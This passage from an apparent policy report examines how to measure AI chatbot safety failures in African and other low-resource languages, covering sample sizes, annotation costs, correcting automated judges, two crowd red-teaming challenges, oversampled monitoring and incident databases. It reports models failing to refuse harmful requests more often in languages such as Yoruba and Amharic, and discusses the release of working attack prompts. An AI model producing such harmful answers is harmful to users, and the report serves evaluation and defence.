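Using the same prompts in both languages can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose the model refuses 9% of them only in English and 2% only in Hausa, again a difference of 7 points. About 170 prompts would then be enough, because most get the same result in both languages and add little noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same argument for comparing models on identical questions.

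Other sources of error raise the number of prompts needed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small. Ten rewordings of one request also don't count as ten independent prompts. So 370 is a sensible minimum for a gap of this size, even if the prompts are the same in both languages.

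The direct cost of testing is low. Akinode and colleagues paid $0.50 to translate and correct a prompt and $0.20 to label a response. At those rates, 370 prompts in Hausa would cost $185, and having three native speakers each label all of one model's responses would cost another $222. The prompts can be reused, so testing each additional model would cost only $222.

Those rates may be too low for skilled work. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, paid its annotators $18 an hour. To earn that at $0.20 per response, an annotator would have to label 90 responses an hour, or one every 40 seconds. But even if both rates tripled, the first model would cost only about $1,200 per language.

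Recruitment and supervision would add to the cost. *AfriGuard* used 30 annotators, ten language coordinators, three further reviewers and two administrative assistants for its ten languages. A developer starting from nothing would need a similar team but could use the same people for every later model.

Some of the prompts should be direct translations, which are easy to compare with English, and some should come from native speakers, who know what fraud or incitement looks like locally. TukaBench's local prompts were harder in English too, so the local prompts need English versions. Otherwise a tester could mistake the effect of local content for an effect of language. Keeping some prompts private would also help, because developers may train their models on the public ones.

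### Human labels and the judge's errors

In African languages, automated judges disagree with native speakers often enough to distort the results. Paying native speakers to read every response is therefore worth the expense, even though an automated judge costs almost nothing.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction first published in 1978 for imperfect tests. It requires two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it leaves unflagged. Then

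true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge flags 20% of Amharic responses as harmful, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.55, or about 27%. As a check, if 273 of 1,000 responses are harmful, the judge flags about 164 of them and wrongly flags about 36 of the 727 harmless ones, for a total of 200, or 20%.

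Both numbers have to come from human labels in the same language. If the judge's sensitivity in English were 0.90 and the tester used that figure for Amharic, the corrected rate would be 18%, further from the true rate than the uncorrected 20%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when testers reuse one set of human labels for two models. On biology questions, an LLM judge graded one model's answers far more accurately than the other's, and the "corrected" comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler compared models rather than languages, but a judge's accuracy also varies between languages.

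The correction also adds uncertainty, and with a weak judge it adds a lot. Suppose the 20% comes from 370 responses, and native speakers label 200 other randomly chosen responses to measure the judge's errors. They would find about 55 harmful ones. Lee and colleagues' method would then give a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 39% for the true rate. The 200 human labels alone would give a narrower interval, 22% to 34%, so the tester would do better to ignore the judge and report what the native speakers found.

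Fiedler tested another correction method that works better with weak judges, but no method can get much information from a judge that is often wrong. A good judge helps when there are many responses to grade. With a judge sensitivity of 0.90 and 3,700 responses, the corrected rate would be accurate to within about 4 points, compared with 6 for the 200 human labels alone. For a single test of 370 prompts in Amharic or Yoruba, the money is better spent on human labels.

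Running a prompt several times helps determine whether that particular prompt is dangerous, because a model may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run misclassified 7.6% of prompts, while ten or more runs were 98% reliable. But for estimating a language's overall refusal rate, running 370 prompts once is better than running 37 prompts ten times, because 37 prompts cover so few of the things people might ask.

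A reasonable compromise is to run every prompt once, then repeat those about the most serious harms. Even ten runs can miss a rare failure. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 10% of the time, all ten answers will be safe about 35% of the time.

A developer that has results for each language can publish them separately, along with the number of prompts, the deflection rate and the judge's error rates, at almost no extra cost. A company that reports only an average has already collected most of this information.

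### Two trials of community testing

Professional testers may not think of the requests that matter in Kano or Mombasa. Two public challenges tried to find them by recruiting many people who know the local languages.

The mobile industry association GSMA and Zindi, an African data-science platform, ran the African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge in March and April 2026. According to Zindi, it targeted models trained or deployed in Africa. Zindi organiser meganomaly (2026) reports in *Final Scores Are Live* that automated checks cut the 42,329 submitted attacks to 4,216. The resulting benchmark came out on 29 July (tech.africa, *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, 2026).

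Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the other challenge in late 2024. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) covers an event for 54 experts in language and culture from nine countries, and a larger online round. Participants tested four models for cultural bias by asking the kinds of questions ordinary users ask. They did not test whether the models refused dangerous requests.

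| | African challenge | Singapore challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 320 | 54 in person, 308 online |
| Languages | 18 African languages, plus mixed-language prompts | English and eight Asian languages, plus Tamil online |
| Submissions | 42,329 | 2,209 in person, 3,104 online |
| Accepted | 4,216 (10%) | 1,335 in person (60%), 1,887 online (61%) |
| Quality control | AI judges, removal of duplicates, repeat runs | Trained human annotators |

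The African challenge was cheap, partly because most participants worked for nothing. It awarded only five prizes, from $400 to $2,000. These totalled $5,000, or about $1.19 per accepted test, excluding the organisers' time and the cost of running the models.

The benchmark's coverage was uneven. By GSMA's figures, about 1,400 tests, a third of the total, are in Swahili. Hausa has about 910, Yoruba 590, Igbo 390 and Amharic about 140. The eight languages with the most tests account for 95% of the benchmark, so the other ten average at most about 20 tests each. A future challenge could pay more for tests in Amharic or Wolof than for tests in Swahili.

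The automated judges are the weakest part of the design. Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5 scored the attacks, Claude Sonnet settled disagreements, and the organiser's account mentions no human labelling. A newer Qwen model understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts in Anyanwu and colleagues' test. The organisers checked that each attack worked repeatedly, which removes flukes, but a judge that misreads Yoruba may misread it the same way every time. Native speakers could check a random sample of 200 accepted tests for about $120 at TukaBench's rates.

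In Singapore, human annotators rejected about 40% of what participants had flagged, partly because people disagree about what counts as bias. Annotators struggled to label borderline answers as either harmful or not harmful, and those at the in-person event had trouble finishing in time. IMDA called annotation the hardest part of the project and recommended using several reviewers for regional languages.

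Neither challenge measured how often models fail. The African benchmark contains only attacks that worked. Singapore's "success rates" of 49% in English and 67% in the regional languages are shares of the responses that participants chose to flag. Participants earned more points for getting a biased answer in a single prompt, which may help explain why 86% of the accepted cases took only one prompt.

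The challenges are better at finding new kinds of failure. For example, participants in Singapore found that flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, led models to produce stereotypes. Testers can turn such discoveries into fixed prompts and run them on every new model. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes Singapore's 2026 challenge, which had more than 80 participants and tested for data leaks instead of bias.

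### Why a uniform sample misses rare languages

A test shows how a model responds to prompts that someone thought to write. To find out what happens in real use, a company has to look at real conversations, but a simple random sample contains very few in rare languages.

Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a month, of which 0.2%, or 20,000, are in Swahili. The company reviews a random 100,000, which include about 200 in Swahili. If reviewers find no harmful answers among the 200, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. (This limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. At that rate, 200 conversations would contain no harmful answers about 5% of the time.) So the company could be giving about 300 harmful answers a month in Swahili without finding any in its review.

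Most conversations are harmless, so 1.5% would be a very high rate. At a more plausible 0.5%, or 100 harmful answers a month, the sample would have a 37% chance of containing none. The limits also hold only if reviewers recognise every harmful answer they see. If they or their classifier catch only 60% of harmful answers, finding none rules out only rates above about 2.5%.

The company can fix this by oversampling, which means reviewing a larger share of the conversations in rare languages. If it reviewed 3,000 conversations in Swahili and 97,000 in other languages, finding no harm in the Swahili conversations would rule out a harm rate above 0.1% in that language. The sample for the other languages would shrink by less than 3%.

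To calculate an overall rate, the company then has to weight each language by its real share of traffic. Suppose it finds harm in 1% of the Swahili conversations and 0.1% of the others. The unweighted sample gives a rate of 0.127%, but Swahili is only 0.2% of traffic, so the true overall rate is (0.002 × 1%) + (0.998 × 0.1%), or about 0.102%.

Oversampling intrudes more on the privacy of people who use the oversampled language. In this example, the company would review 15% of its Swahili conversations but only 1% of the others. Removing names and limiting who can read the conversations would reduce the intrusion but not eliminate it. Oversampling also relies on software to identify the language, and the software may label a conversation that mixes Swahili and English as English.

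Conversations take longer to read than single test responses, so reviewing 3,000 of them would probably cost a few thousand dollars per language. A company could do this once or twice a year, and more often in languages where its tests have found weak safeguards.

### Getting harms into public records

Better sampling of conversations helps only the company that owns them. For everyone else, the cheapest improvement is to add a language field to incident databases that records the language the person used and the language the system answered in. The field should allow "unknown", and also "not relevant" because many incidents are deepfakes.

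The AI Incident Database has more than 1,700 incidents. Filling in a language field for all of them would take about 280 hours at ten minutes each, and the roughly 70 African incidents would take less than 12. Many entries would be "unknown" because journalists often don't mention the language. That would at least show how much information is missing, though the field wouldn't uncover any new harms.

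Local reporting partners could help close the gaps in incident monitoring. Iradukunda urges funders to support the researchers, journalists and civil society groups who are best placed to notice harm in Africa. In the invented example of five steps from harm to record, making known harms public helped more than scanning more languages. A partner who visits clinics or runs a complaints line in Hausa could also help people connect a harm to a chatbot.

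Nobody has tested how many unreported harms such partners would find. A sensible trial would fund them in two or three places for a year and count how many well-documented cases they add. IMDA also recommends that developers let users report bad outcomes in several languages. This would cost less, but it only helps people who already suspect the AI was at fault.

Iradukunda also wants African governments to set up national monitoring. A national body could collect reports from hospitals, banks and the police without waiting for a newspaper story. But a monitor run by the government might be reluctant to investigate the state's own AI systems, such as the one under suspicion in the Kenyan health authority's case.

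CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, which summarises a 2024 report for US policymakers, recommends measures that could partly close the gaps: an independent agency to investigate incidents, mandatory reporting by companies, voluntary reporting by others, and reports from the public. It warns that voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. A Kenyan or Nigerian system could keep its data comparable by adopting standard fields from the start, including one for language.

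Iradukunda suggests sharing information across borders through the international network of safety institutes and through direct agreements with individual institutes and the EU's AI Office. Kenya is the network's only African member, so Nigeria would need its own agreements. Sharing can spread a warning faster, but only after someone has found the problem, and in the Boko Haram case finding it took far longer than recording it.

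### Will newer models close the gap anyway?

If models keep improving, money spent on Yoruba safety tests might buy results that are out of date within a year. Good evidence supports this view. Newer models in TukaBench usually did better in African languages than older ones, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored almost as well for safety in African languages as in English in *AfriGuard*.

But the improvement isn't automatic or equal. GPT-5.2 still failed to refuse 43% of TukaBench's locally written prompts in Amharic, compared with 17% in English, counting deflections as failures. *AfriGuard* gave Google's open model Gemma 4 much lower safety scores in African languages than in English. Many companies will keep using small, open or older models because they are cheaper, so a gap can persist in products long after the best models have closed it.

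The objection is a good reason to spend on things that last. A report on one model soon loses its value, but test prompts, trained native speakers and a language field in incident records will still be useful for the next model. If the newest models do well in every language tested, cheap repeat tests will show it, and the money can go to untested languages.

### Would publishing weaknesses help attackers?

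If a table shows that a model fails most often in Zulu, attackers learn which language to try. This risk is real but probably small, because researchers have publicised the general weakness since 2023 and an attacker can find a serious gap without the table. TukaBench measured a 58% failure rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Yoruba. At that rate, two unrelated requests would have an 82% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

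Unlike an attacker, a hospital or bank choosing a chatbot needs a reliable failure rate, which takes hundreds of prompts and people to read the answers. Publishing failure rates by language therefore helps buyers more than it helps attackers.

Publishing the exact prompts is riskier, especially when testers have confirmed that they work. The African challenge released 4,216 of them, which lets other researchers build on the work but also gives attackers tested material. A safer approach is to publish rates and broad categories of harm, give developers time to fix serious failures before releasing any working prompts, and never release prompts about weapons that could cause mass casualties.

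### What to fund first

The investments below are ranked mainly by how much each would reveal for its cost. The cost estimates are rough and exclude management.

| Rank | Investment | Gap it closes | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests labelled by native speakers, with results published by language | Nobody knows the failure rate | About $400–1,200 per language for the first model | Strong |
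| 2 | Oversampling rare languages in monitoring | Companies miss harm in real use | Probably a few thousand dollars per language and round | Sound arithmetic, no published trial |
| 3 | A language field in incident records | Nobody can count language failures | About 280 hours for one database's existing records | Certain but limited benefit |
| 4 | Local reporting partners | Harm never becomes public | Salaries for a year or more | Indirect |
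| 5 | Community challenges | Testers don't know what to ask | $5,000 in prizes, plus organisers and much unpaid work | Two trials, neither of which measured failure rates |
| 6 | National monitoring and cross-border sharing | Authorities don't hear about harm | New staff and probably new laws | Weak so far |

Tests come first because they are cheap, quick and open to anyone with access to the model. They have already found large failures that did not show up in English tests or in averages across languages. Companies could use the results to decide which languages to oversample, which only they can do.

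The language field ranks above local partners mainly because it costs little. With a large budget, partners could well be the better investment, since they might find harms that no database has recorded and no company knows about. If partners reported dozens of well-documented cases in a one-year trial, they should move to second place.

Community challenges would rank higher if native speakers checked the results and the organisers paid more of the participants. National monitoring could eventually matter more than anything else on the list, because a government can require hospitals and companies to report incidents. It ranks last because it would take years to build, whereas the tests and reporting partners could start now, and a new agency could learn from them what to look for.
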